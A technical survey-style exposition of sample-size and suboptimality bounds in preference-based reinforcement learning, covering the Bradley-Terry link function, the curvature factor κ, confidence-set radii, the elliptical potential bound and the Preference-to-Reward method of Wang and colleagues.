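# Suboptimality bounds for preference-based reinforcement learning: dimension, link-function curvature and sample size

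## The learning problem and how to read its bounds

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from comparisons of behaviours instead of numerical rewards. In standard reinforcement learning, the program receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximize the total. For many tasks nobody can specify a suitable reward, but a person who cannot score a robot's gait or a chatbot's answer can usually pick the better of two. Developers use such comparisons to fine-tune large language models, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

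Collecting human judgements takes time and money, so it is useful to know how many are enough. Researchers usually answer this with a suboptimality bound, which is an upper limit, valid with high probability, on how far the learned behaviour falls short of the best one. These bounds depend mainly on the number of comparisons T, the number of features d and a curvature factor κ, which is large when the outcome of some comparisons is almost certain in advance. Published bounds differ in their powers of d and κ, in some cases because the methods are better and in others because the papers use similar names for different quantities.

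### Trajectories, policies and linear rewards

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A trajectory τ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Because actions and transitions can be random, the same policy can produce different trajectories, and its value V(π) is the total reward it collects on average.

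Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with endless trajectories, in which a reward h steps ahead counts only γ^h times its face value, for a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Their reward is linear: r(s, a) = ⟨θ\*, φ(s, a)⟩. Here φ is a known map that describes each state and action by d numbers, the features, and θ\* is an unknown list of d weights. Adding up the discounted features along a trajectory gives φ(τ), and averaging φ(τ) over the trajectories of a policy gives φ(π). The value then takes the simple form

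V(π) = ⟨θ\*, φ(π)⟩.

Much of the theory depends on this line, which reduces what the learner does not know about the person's preferences to d numbers, however many states there are. With a good estimate of θ\*, the learner can therefore rank all policies, including untried ones, as long as it can also work out which features each policy produces.

Other papers use different settings, and the meaning of d changes slightly between them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider trajectories of H steps with separate weights for each step, so d features give Hd unknown weights. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, allow nonlinear reward functions. They replace d with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a learner who has seen the rewards of all earlier behaviours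 can still mispredict the reward of a new one. For linear rewards it is Õ(d), meaning of order d up to logarithmic factors. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study a contextual bandit, which has no sequence of states. The learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and picks one action, such as an answer.

### From reward gaps to answers

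In a comparison a person looks at two trajectories τ and τ′ and names the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people answer at random, with odds that depend on the reward gap x = ⟨θ\*, φ(τ) − φ(τ′)⟩:

P(the person prefers τ to τ′) = σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the link function. Wang and colleagues allow other link functions, provided that the learner knows σ, that σ(0) = 1/2 and that its slope stays above some α > 0 on the range of possible gaps. Only the gap matters in this model, so adding the same constant to the reward of every trajectory changes neither the person's answers nor the ranking of policies. Doubling θ\*, however, doubles every gap and makes the person more consistent.

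The slope of σ determines how much an answer reveals. For the logistic function the slope is σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and multiplying out the reciprocal gives

1/σ′(x) = (1 + e^(−x))(1 + e^x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x).

| Reward gap x | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | 1/σ′(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2,983 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 |

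Suppose that a learner repeats one comparison many times and measures the frequency of each answer with an error of 0.01. Multiplying this error by 1/σ′ gives the approximate error in the reward gap. The result is 0.04 near a gap of 0 and more than 0.5 near a gap of 4. At a gap of 8 the measurement is almost useless for estimating the gap, because a gap of 5 would produce a frequency within 0.01 of the one observed. The person answering nearly always prefers the same trajectory at either gap, so the learner can tell which trajectory is better but not by how much.

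The curvature factor κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all gaps that can occur. Since 1/σ′ rises with the size of the gap, a largest gap of R gives κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), which grows exponentially with R. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues bound the weights by ‖θ‖ ≤ B and the features by ‖φ(s, a)‖ ≤ L. The discounted features of a trajectory then have length at most L/(1 − γ), those of two trajectories differ by at most twice that, and κ is of order e^(2BL/(1 − γ)). With B = L = 1 and γ = 0.8, the largest gap is 10 and κ is about 22,000. Raising γ to 0.9 doubles the effective horizon, which raises the largest gap to 20 and κ to about 485 million.

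κ is a worst case over every weight vector that the assumptions allow, so a needlessly large bound B inflates it even if the person's real preferences are mild. Printed formulas for κ also need checking. Zhan and colleagues define κ over gaps of at most r_max, the largest total reward of a trajectory, but print it with exp(2r_max). The identity above gives exp(r_max), which is also the order they use later in the paper. Using the printed formula would roughly square κ.

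### Suboptimality and sample size

The suboptimality of an output policy π̂ is the value it gives away:

SubOpt(π̂) = V(π\*) − V(π̂),

where π\* is a best policy. A policy is ε-optimal if this difference is at most ε. In a Markov decision process the value is an average over starting states. Das and colleagues instead take the largest shortfall over all contexts, which is a stricter test, since a policy that fails badly on one rare prompt can still look good on average.

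Most bounds in this field have the form SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C/√T, where C collects everything except the number of comparisons. To guarantee an error of ε it is enough that C/√T ≤ ε, and solving for T gives

T ≥ C²/ε².

Halving the permitted error thus quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Every factor inside C is also squared, so √κ in an error bound becomes κ in a sample size, and κ becomes κ². When the largest gap is 8, κ is about 3,000 and κ² is about 8.9 million. Readers who compare an error bound from one paper with a sample size from another can easily misjudge which result is better.

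The resulting sample sizes are upper bounds for the worst problem that the assumptions allow, and an actual task may need far fewer comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, for example, turn an error of order √(κd³/T) into a sample size of order κd³/ε². With ten features, a largest gap of 8 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 300 million, before constants and logarithms. The formula is still useful for working out how the bound changes with the number of features, the reward range or the required accuracy.

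A complete statement also includes a failure probability δ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the usual definition, in which an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs an ε-optimal policy after at most N(ε, δ) episodes.

### Regret, a random draw and a final policy

Many theorems bound regret instead of suboptimality. Regret is the total value lost by the policies used during learning. If the learner runs a pair of policies π_t and π′_t in round t in order to obtain two trajectories for comparison, the regret after T rounds is

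R(T) = Σ_t [V(π\*) − ½(V(π_t) + V(π′_t))].

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) calls this dueling regret, as opposed to cardinal regret, which counts the loss from one policy per round. Dueling regret suits a deployed system whose users are affected by both of the options they see. If the comparisons belong to a separate training phase, mistakes during that phase matter less and the suboptimality of the output is the more natural measure. The two measures can share the same notation, since Das and colleagues write R(T) for suboptimality and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use it for regret.

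After T rounds, a learner with a regret bound can output a policy by choosing uniformly at random from the 2T policies it has used. This policy's expected suboptimality is the average loss per policy, which equals R(T)/T. Regret of C√T therefore gives an expected suboptimality of C/√T, and the rule for sample sizes applies as before. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same conversion for ordinary reward-based learning, with one policy per episode.

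A policy drawn at random from the learner's rounds can have a small expected loss and still be bad with probability above δ. Suppose a learner loses 1 in each of √T rounds and nothing in the others. Its regret is √T and its average loss is 1/√T, but a single draw picks a bad policy with probability 1/√T, and pushing that risk below δ takes 1/δ² rounds. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) converts a regret bound into a high-probability guarantee by running the learner until its expected average regret is below εδ. Markov's inequality then ensures that a single draw is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. With regret C√T, this takes C²/(ε²δ²) rounds, which is 400 times C²/ε² for δ = 0.05. In bounds that treat δ directly, the dependence on δ is usually only a factor of order log(1/δ).

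Kausik and colleagues state that, with high probability, the suboptimality of a uniformly drawn policy is at most R(T, δ)/T plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/T). Their proof begins by replacing the value of the drawn policy with the average over all possible draws, so the bound holds for a mixture that draws a new policy at the start of every episode. It does not cover a single policy drawn once and kept.

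Low regret alone does not imply that the last policy used is good. Suppose a learner runs optimal policies in every round except rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where both of its policies fall short of optimal by 1. Its regret after T rounds is at most √T, which matches the growth rate in the usual theorems. But if it stops after 10,000 rounds, the last policy is one of the bad ones. A learner that keeps exploring occasionally can behave this way. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) uses a stronger property, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of rounds with an error above ε for all ε at once. Uniform-PAC implies both a regret bound and convergence to optimal policies. The learner in the example violates it because its bad rounds never stop.

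A near-optimal output does not imply low regret either. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse a pure-exploration variant of their algorithm whose policies can be poor throughout, so its regret may grow in proportion to T. They still prove that its output is within order 1/√T of the optimum, up to logarithmic factors.

These authors call the guarantee for such an output a last-iterate guarantee. Here the last iterate is often a policy that the learner computes once, at the end, from averaged parameter estimates, whereas in optimisation the term normally means the final member of the sequence that an algorithm produces. Both Das and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues estimate the weights in every round as θ̂_t, take the mean θ̄ = (1/T) Σ_t θ̂_t, and output a policy π̂ that is best, or nearly best, for the reward with weights θ̄. This policy may differ from every policy used before.

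The averaging serves the proof. If π̂ is exactly optimal for θ̄, then ⟨θ̄, φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)⟩ cannot be positive, and subtracting it from the suboptimality gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ ⟨θ\* − θ̄, φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)⟩ = (1/T) Σ_t ⟨θ\* − θ̂_t, φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)⟩.

The error of the one final policy is now an average of estimation errors over all rounds. A confidence set, which contains θ\* with high probability, limits each of these errors, and the sum of the errors grows only like √T if the learner chooses its comparisons well. The guarantee therefore covers a single policy that a developer could deploy, with no random draw required.

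### Comparisons and trajectories

A sample size can count either human answers or runs in the environment. Wang and colleagues reserve "sample complexity" for interactions with the environment and "query complexity" for calls to human evaluators. Zhan and colleagues write N_tra for the number of trajectory pairs and N_hum for the number of human labels. Either count can be larger. A learner may collect many trajectories and show people only a few, or, as in Wang and colleagues' method, ask people about the same pair repeatedly to average out the noise.

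How much the distinction matters depends on κ. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, Zhan and colleagues restate an earlier result by Pacchiano and colleagues as requiring

N_tra = N_hum = Õ((|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε²).

Their own method needs the same number of trajectory pairs but only N_hum = Õ(κ²d²/ε²) labels. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, the term |S|²|A|d is 100 million. If gaps never exceed 4, κ²d² is about 320,000, and people answer roughly 300 times fewer questions than under the older bound. If gaps can reach 8, κ²d² rises to about 890 million, which exceeds |S|²|A|d, and the saving almost disappears.

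Published comparisons sometimes mix counts of trajectory pairs with counts of human labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their own bound of κd³/ε² with a bound of (|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε² for Zhan and colleagues. The latter bound counts trajectory pairs; Zhan and colleagues' count of human labels lacks the term in |S| and |A|. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' T counts rounds, each with one pair of trajectories and one comparison. It excludes any experience used by the RL oracle, the subroutine they call in every round to find a near-optimal policy for a given reward.

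## How the link function's curvature enters the reward estimate

Some published sample sizes contain κ and others contain κ². The difference comes mainly from how each analysis treats the randomness of human answers, and it appears even when the learner estimates a single reward gap.

### One gap, estimated from repeated answers

Suppose that a learner asks about the same two trajectories n times and wants to know their reward gap x to within ε. It solves σ(x̂) = p̂ for the estimate x̂, where p̂ is the fraction of answers that favour the first trajectory. Inverting σ multiplies a small error in p̂ by 1/σ′(x), so

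standard error of x̂ ≈ (1/σ′(x)) · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = σ(x).

Let x be the largest gap that can occur, so that 1/σ′(x) = κ. Any yes-or-no answer has a variance p(1 − p) of at most 1/4, and with this bound, n = κ²/(4ε²) is enough to bring the standard error down to ε. In the Bradley–Terry model, p(1 − p) is exactly σ′(x), which is 1/κ here. Answers about a large gap are nearly always the same, so their variance is small and n = κ/ε² is enough.

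| Gap x | Answers needed for ε = 0.1, variance bounded by 1/4 | Answers needed for ε = 0.1, true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 2,270 | 950 |
| 4 | 80,100 | 5,660 |
| 8 | 2.2 × 10^8 | 3.0 × 10^5 |

The two columns differ by a factor of κ/4. The smaller figure for a gap of 8 also follows from a simple count. At that gap the person picks the worse trajectory about once in 3,000 answers, and estimating x means estimating how often this happens. Since x is the logarithm of the odds, an error of 0.1 in x is an error of about 10% in that rate. A count of 100 rare events is typically accurate to about 10%, and collecting 100 takes about 300,000 comparisons.

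The learner does not know x in advance, but it can still benefit from the smaller variance. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the answers and leads to a sample size that scales with κ². Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance and adds a correction of order 1/n to the error in p̂. Multiplying by κ makes this correction of order κ/n, which is only about ε² when n is near κ/ε². Both inequalities multiply the sample size by a factor of order log(1/δ).

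No unbiased estimator can do better than κ/ε² with these answers. The limit comes from the Fisher information of a comparison, which measures how strongly the probability of the answer depends on the gap:

I(x) = σ′(x)²/(σ(x)(1 − σ(x))).

By the Cramér–Rao inequality, every unbiased estimator of x from n answers has a variance of at least 1/(n·I(x)), where I(x) is the Fisher information of one answer. For the logistic function, I(x) = σ′(x), so the variance is at least κ/n at the largest gap.

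### From one gap to d weights

In the full problem the learner compares many different pairs and estimates all d weights together. Write z_s = φ(τ_s) − φ(τ′_s) for the feature difference in comparison s, and let y_s be 1 if the person prefers τ_s and 0 otherwise. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector under which the observed answers are most probable. It minimizes the loss

ℓ(θ) = −Σ_s [y_s log σ(⟨θ, z_s⟩) + (1 − y_s) log σ(−⟨θ, z_s⟩)]

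over all θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B. This is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

Two matrices describe how much the data reveal about each direction in the space of weights:

V = λI + Σ_s z_s z_sᵀ

H(θ) = λI + Σ_s σ′(⟨θ, z_s⟩) z_s z_sᵀ

The design matrix V (unrelated to the value V(π)) records which feature differences the learner has compared. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss plus the same small regulariser λI. It weights each comparison by the slope of the link function, and hence by the comparison's Fisher information. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so H ⪰ V/κ, meaning that vᵀHv ≥ vᵀVv/κ for every vector v.

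Analysts measure the estimation error in the norm ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv), which gives more weight to directions that the learner has explored well. The error in the predicted gap for any feature difference z then satisfies

|⟨θ̂ − θ\*, z⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_V · ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first factor is at most the radius of the confidence set, and the second is large if the learner has rarely compared anything similar to z.

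We can estimate the radius from a special case in which each comparison isolates one feature, so that z_s is always one of the d coordinate vectors. If feature i comes up n_i times, then, ignoring λ, V is diagonal with entries n_i, and ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²_V is the sum of n_i times the squared error in weight i. By the one-gap calculation, each squared error is at most about κ/n_i, so the sum is at most about κd and the radius at most about √(κd). With the variance bound of 1/4 instead, the same calculation gives a radius of κ√d/2.

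### A radius of order κ√d

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the larger of these radii for arbitrary feature differences. They consider a fixed dataset of n comparisons. In the notation used here, their estimation theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_V ≤ C · √(κ²(d + log(1/δ)) + λB²),

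where C is a universal constant.

The proof compares the slope of the loss at θ\* with its curvature. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ\*. The loss curves upwards by at least 1/κ per unit of squared distance in the V norm, so moving from θ\* to θ̂ adds a term of order ‖Δ‖²_V/κ to its linear approximation. But θ̂ minimizes the loss, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ\*), and the slope at θ\* must make up for the added term. Leaving the regulariser aside, this gives

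‖Δ‖_V ≤ κ · ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖_{V⁻¹}, up to a constant.

The gradient at the true weights is pure noise. It equals the sum of −(y_s − σ(⟨θ\*, z_s⟩)) z_s over all comparisons. Each deviation y_s − σ(⟨θ\*, z_s⟩) has mean zero and is at most 1 in absolute value, which Zhu and colleagues use to bound the norm of the gradient by order √(d + log(1/δ)). Multiplying by κ gives the theorem. The extra √κ comes from the bound on the gradient, because it treats answers about one-sided comparisons as if they were as noisy as answers about close ones.

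Substituting the true variance here would not fix the proof. A dataset can contain both close comparisons, whose variance is near 1/4, and lopsided ones, whose curvature is near 1/κ. Because the proof bounds noise and curvature separately, it would still combine the largest variance with the smallest curvature, even though no single comparison has both.

Another theorem in the same paper also shows this looseness. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for large n, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information. That corresponds to a radius of at most order √(κd) in the V norm. Their lower bound matches their suboptimality guarantee in d and n, but it does not contain κ, so it does not show that the factor κ is necessary.

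The theorem's statement defines κ for gaps of up to LB, but feature differences can have length 2L, so the proof correctly uses 2LB. For LB = 4, κ is 57 under the stated definition and 2,983 under the one in the proof. The proof also treats the noise terms as independent, which is justified if the learner fixes all the pairs before seeing any answers. A different argument is needed if the learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers.

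### The likelihood-ratio set

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, supply one that covers adaptive choices and whose radius does not contain κ. Their confidence set consists of all weight vectors that explain the answers almost as well as the best one:

{θ : ‖θ‖ ≤ B and ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ β²}.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains θ\* after every round simultaneously, for

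β² = log(1/δ) + d log(2eBG/d).

G is the steepest slope of the loss within the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B. The formula applies when 2BG ≥ d, which holds after a few rounds in most problems. If feature differences have length at most 1, each comparison adds at most 1 to the slope, so G is at most the number of comparisons.

The proof starts from the likelihood ratio M(θ) = exp(ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ)), the probability of the observed answers under θ divided by their probability under θ\*. Each new answer multiplies this ratio by a factor whose mean is 1, however the learner chose the comparison. The ratio is therefore a martingale (its expected next value equals its current value), and so is its average over all θ in the ball. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this average ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

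It remains to show that the average would be large if θ\* explained the answers much worse than θ̂. Shrink the ball towards θ̂ by a factor c. The shrunken ball has a share c^d of the original volume, and within it the loss exceeds ℓ(θ̂) by at most 2BGc. The average of M is therefore at least c^d · exp(ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ̂) − 2BGc). Unless the event of probability δ occurs, this is below 1/δ, which gives

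ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2BGc.

Choosing c = d/(2BG) gives the stated β². Lee and colleagues obtain the same result with a slightly longer proof that uses a PAC-Bayesian inequality. The factor d comes from the volume c^d, and the argument does not use the curvature of σ.

For ten features, 10,000 comparisons, feature differences of length at most 1, B = 8 and δ = 0.05, β² is about 110. Doubling B to 16 raises β² to about 117 and κ from 2,983 to 8.9 million.

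κ returns when the analyst replaces this set by an ellipsoid. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do so by expanding the loss around θ̂. The linear term of the expansion cannot be negative at θ\*, because θ̂ is the minimizer within the ball. The quadratic term is at least 1/(2κ) times the squared distance, measured by the sum of the z_s z_sᵀ. Adding back the regulariser gives

‖θ\* − θ̂‖²_V ≤ 2κβ² + 4λB².

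The published lemma has κβ² where it should have 2κβ², because its proof omits a factor of 1/2 from the integral in the Taylor remainder. The proof therefore does not justify the set built with the printed constants. The error does not change the order of the radius, which is √(κd) up to logarithms.

The likelihood-ratio argument reduces the radius by a factor of √κ because it bounds how far the loss at θ\* is above its minimum, instead of bounding the slope there. For a quadratic loss with curvature 1/κ, a height of β² above the minimum gives a squared distance of order κβ². Bounded noise guarantees only a slope of order √d, which gives a squared distance of order κ²d. With ten features and a largest gap of 8, √(κd) is about 170 and κ√d is about 9,400. The slope argument's radius is therefore larger by a factor of √κ ≈ 55, which increases the number of comparisons needed by a factor of κ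 ≈ 3,000.

### Measuring the error with the Hessian

κ seems to disappear when the error is measured in the norm of H. For fixed comparisons, the gradient noise at θ\* has covariance Σ_s σ′(⟨θ\*, z_s⟩) z_s z_sᵀ, which is H(θ\*) without the regulariser. The expected value of ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖² in the norm of H⁻¹ is therefore at most d. A small slope reduces a comparison's curvature and its noise variance by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. To first order, ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_H is the same size as the gradient in the H⁻¹ norm, about √d.

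A complete proof must also account for the slope σ′ differing between θ̂ and θ\*. The logistic function is self-concordant, meaning that |σ″| ≤ σ′, so changing a gap by u changes the slope by a factor of at most e^|u|. Das and colleagues use this to derive a radius of order B^(3/2)·√d in the norm of H(θ̂), which Lee and colleagues later improved to order √(Bd). Both radii are polynomial in B, whereas κ is exponential in B.

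A bound on suboptimality needs the error in rewards, however, and converting back brings κ in again. In the one-gap problem H is nσ′(x), or n/κ at the largest gap. An error of 1 in the H norm is then an error of √(κ/n) in the gap itself, exactly as before. With d features, the conversion uses the inequality

‖z‖_{H⁻¹} ≤ √κ · ‖z‖_{V⁻¹},

which follows from H ⪰ V/κ and is the step at which √κ enters the theorem of Das and colleagues. Going through H can even make the constants worse. In the example with β² ≈ 110, the ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues has a radius of about 45 in the H norm. Multiplying by √κ gives about 2,400 in the V norm, compared with about 810 for the direct bound.

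H is still the more informative matrix when the compared trajectories are close in value. If all true gaps in the data are at most 2, then H(θ\*) ⪰ V/9.5, and the conversion introduces a factor of about 3, even if the assumptions allow gaps of 8. The general theorems cannot assume that the gaps are this small, and whether a learner can keep them small is part of the larger question of whether κ is needed at all. H takes more computation to maintain than V, because its weights change with every new estimate, while each comparison changes V by a single rank-one term. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues work with V for this reason, and Das and colleagues switch to it in the practical version of their algorithm.

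### Other link functions

The improvement from κ² to κ depends on the identity σ′ = σ(1 − σ), which holds for the logistic function but not for link functions in general. For other links, the number of answers needed to estimate a gap is about 1/(I(x)ε²), where I(x) = σ′²/(σ(1 − σ)).

In the probit model, σ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At a gap of 4, its inverse slope is about 7,470, but 1/I is only about 1,770. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 177,000 answers, a quarter of what the formula κ/ε² suggests. Replacing the variance of an answer with its upper bound of 1/4 would raise the figure to 1.4 billion.

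For other links, κ² is correct. One example is σ(x) = 1/2 + x/κ, which describes a person whose answers are almost random even when one trajectory is clearly better. Near x = 0 the variance is 1/4, so the Fisher information is 4/κ² and the learner needs κ²/(4ε²) answers. With κ = 100, a gap of 1 moves the probability from 50% to 51%, and measuring it to within 0.1 takes about 250,000 answers instead of the 10,000 that κ/ε² would give. This link satisfies the conditions of Wang and colleagues with α = 1/κ, so a factor of κ² is unavoidable for the class of links they allow when they estimate gaps by asking the same question repeatedly.

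Several other steps of the logistic analysis need changes. For most links, unlike the logistic, the Hessian of the loss depends on the answers, and the loss may not be convex. The radii of order B^(3/2)·√d and √(Bd) rely on self-concordance. The likelihood-ratio set carries over because, as Lee and colleagues point out, their proof works for any distribution of answers, provided that the slope of the loss is bounded. Turning this set into an ellipsoid requires replacing 1/κ with the smallest curvature of −log σ and −log(1 − σ) over the possible gaps. For the nearly random person, this curvature is of order 1/κ², so the radius is again of order κ√d.

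### The elliptical potential bound

A confidence radius of √(κd) gives one factor of √d. The second comes from ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}, the uncertainty about the direction that the learner compares. Let V_t be the design matrix before round t, and suppose that every z_t has length at most D. The elliptical potential bound, a standard tool from the theory of linear bandits, is

Σ_t min{1, ‖z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}} ≤ 2d log(1 + TD²/(dλ)),

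where the sum runs over T rounds. It holds for every sequence of comparisons, including one chosen to make the sum as large as possible.

The proof tracks the determinant of V_t, which grows as the confidence ellipsoid shrinks in volume. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}, so a comparison in an uncertain direction increases it substantially. The determinant starts at λ^d. After T rounds, the d eigenvalues sum to at most dλ + TD², and their product is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most (λ + TD²/d)^d. Its logarithm therefore grows by at most d log(1 + TD²/(dλ)). The bound follows because min{1, w} ≤ 2 log(1 + w) for every w ≥ 0.

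With ten features, a million rounds and λ = D = 1, the right-hand side is about 230. For a learner that cycles through the ten coordinate directions, the sum is about 121, so the bound is within a factor of two of the sum for this simple design. The average squared uncertainty per round is at most 0.00023, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of ‖z_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} is at most 0.015. In general this average is of order √(d/T).

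In reinforcement learning the learner chooses policies, but V_t contains the features of the random trajectories those policies produce. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extend the bound to this case. Using Freedman's inequality, a concentration result for sequences in which each term may depend on the past, they show that the expected uncertainties sum to at most twice the observed ones plus a term of order log(1/δ). They also remove the truncation at 1, which matters in early rounds when D² is large compared with λ. At most order d log(1 + D²/λ) rounds have an uncertainty above 1, so removing the truncation adds a term to the bound that does not grow with T.

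Multiplying the radius by the average uncertainty gives an average error in the compared gaps of order

√(κd) · √(d/T) = d√(κ/T).

Using the radius from Zhu and colleagues would give a bound of κd/√T. Reaching an error of ε would then take κ²d²/ε² comparisons instead of κd²/ε². With ten features, a largest gap of 8 and ε = 0.1, that is about 89 billion comparisons instead of 30 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

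This average covers only the directions the learner has compared, but the suboptimality of its output depends on φ(π\*) − φ(π̂), a direction it may never have tried. If the learner kept comparing the same two trajectories, the potential bound would still hold, but most of θ\* would remain unknown. To obtain d√(κ/T) for the final policy, the learner has to choose comparisons at least as uncertain as the direction that separates its output from the best policy. Das and colleagues do this by always querying the most uncertain pair, which requires searching all available pairs.

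## Turning comparisons into reward labels: the method of Wang et al.

Wang and colleagues use an ordinary RL algorithm that learns from numerical rewards, without searching for the most uncertain pair. The algorithm explores the environment as usual, while a software interface called Preference-to-Reward (P2R) converts a person's comparisons into approximate reward labels for it. P2R needs new comparisons only for trajectories whose reward the earlier answers do not already determine.

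### The interface step by step

At the start the learner runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. The interface stores a set of candidate reward functions, which at first contains every function in the assumed class. Whenever the RL algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface goes through these steps:

1. If τ already has a label, the interface returns the same label again.
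2. Otherwise it compares the gaps r(τ) − r(τ₀) that the candidates r predict. If no two predictions differ by 2ε₀ or more, it returns any one of them, and nobody has to answer a question.
3. If the predictions differ by more, a person compares τ with τ₀ m times. The interface takes the fraction p̂ of answers that favour τ and solves σ(r̂) = p̂ for the label r̂. If no possible gap solves the equation, it takes the one that comes closest.
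4. It then discards every candidate whose squared errors on the human-based labels, Σ_i (r(τ_i) − r(τ₀) − r̂_i)², add up to more than β = ε₀²/4.

Every label is measured relative to τ₀, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Suppose that rewards are linear in two features, that τ₀ has features (0, 0), and that people have already labelled trajectories with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The remaining candidates then lie in a disc of radius ε₀/2 centred on the point whose coordinates are the two labels. For a trajectory with features (½, ½), the candidates' predictions differ by at most 0.71ε₀, so the interface labels it without new comparisons. For features (5, 5), the predictions can differ by 7.1ε₀ because extrapolation magnifies the remaining errors, so the interface requests new comparisons. With linear rewards, the test in step 2 means solving two convex optimisation problems,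 one for the largest prediction and one for the smallest.

Wang and colleagues compare this design with two simpler ones. In the first, the developer requests a comparison for every trajectory that the RL algorithm generates, so the human workload grows with the number of trajectories and training stops at every step to wait for an answer. In the second, the developer learns the whole reward function before running the RL algorithm. Without a good existing dataset, this requires exploring the environment, which can be as hard as the original problem. P2R leaves the exploration to the RL algorithm and collects human comparisons in a small number of batches, one for each trajectory that fails the test.

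### How many trajectories need a person

The number of batches is at most the eluder dimension of the reward class. Call a trajectory τ ε-independent of τ_1, …, τ_n if the class contains two functions f and g with

√(Σ_j (f(τ_j) − g(τ_j))²) ≤ ε and |f(τ) − g(τ)| ≥ ε.

A trajectory τ is ε′-independent of the trajectories before it if two functions in the class nearly agree on those trajectories but differ by more than ε′ on τ. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is ε′-independent of its predecessors, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) point out in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* that this generalises the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which none is a linear combination of its predecessors.

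For linear rewards, the determinant argument behind the elliptical potential bound shows why only about d trajectories, up to a logarithmic factor, can each be ε-independent of their predecessors. Let v be the difference between the weight vectors of f and g, so that ‖v‖ ≤ 2B, and let z_j be the features of τ_j relative to τ₀. With λ = ε²/(4B²) in the design matrix V, if a new trajectory τ with relative features z is ε-independent of its predecessors, then ‖v‖²_V ≤ 2ε² and the gap |⟨v, z⟩| is at least ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹} ≥ 1/2, so adding τ multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1.5. The determinant can grow this way only about d log(1/ε) times.

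Other classes can have a much larger eluder dimension. If exactly one of n trajectories has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the class contains only n functions, but its eluder dimension is n, because a learner may have to check the trajectories one by one. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) explains that the eluder dimension differs from the VC dimension of supervised learning because a learner that explores needs to be sure that it will gain useful information, not just that it could. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, the eluder dimension is already exponential for a single ReLU neuron, the simplest building block of many neural networks. The theorem for P2R formally covers nonlinear rewards, but its bound is of little use for the neural networks that developers normally train as reward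 models.

Nonlinear rewards bring a second complication. Comparisons reveal rewards only up to a constant, so Wang and colleagues measure the dimension of the reward class with all constant shifts added. This adds at most one feature to a linear class. For a general class with eluder dimension d_R and rewards between 0 and H, their bound on the enlarged dimension is of order H·d_R^(3/2)/ε, which grows as the required accuracy increases. Below, d denotes the enlarged dimension.

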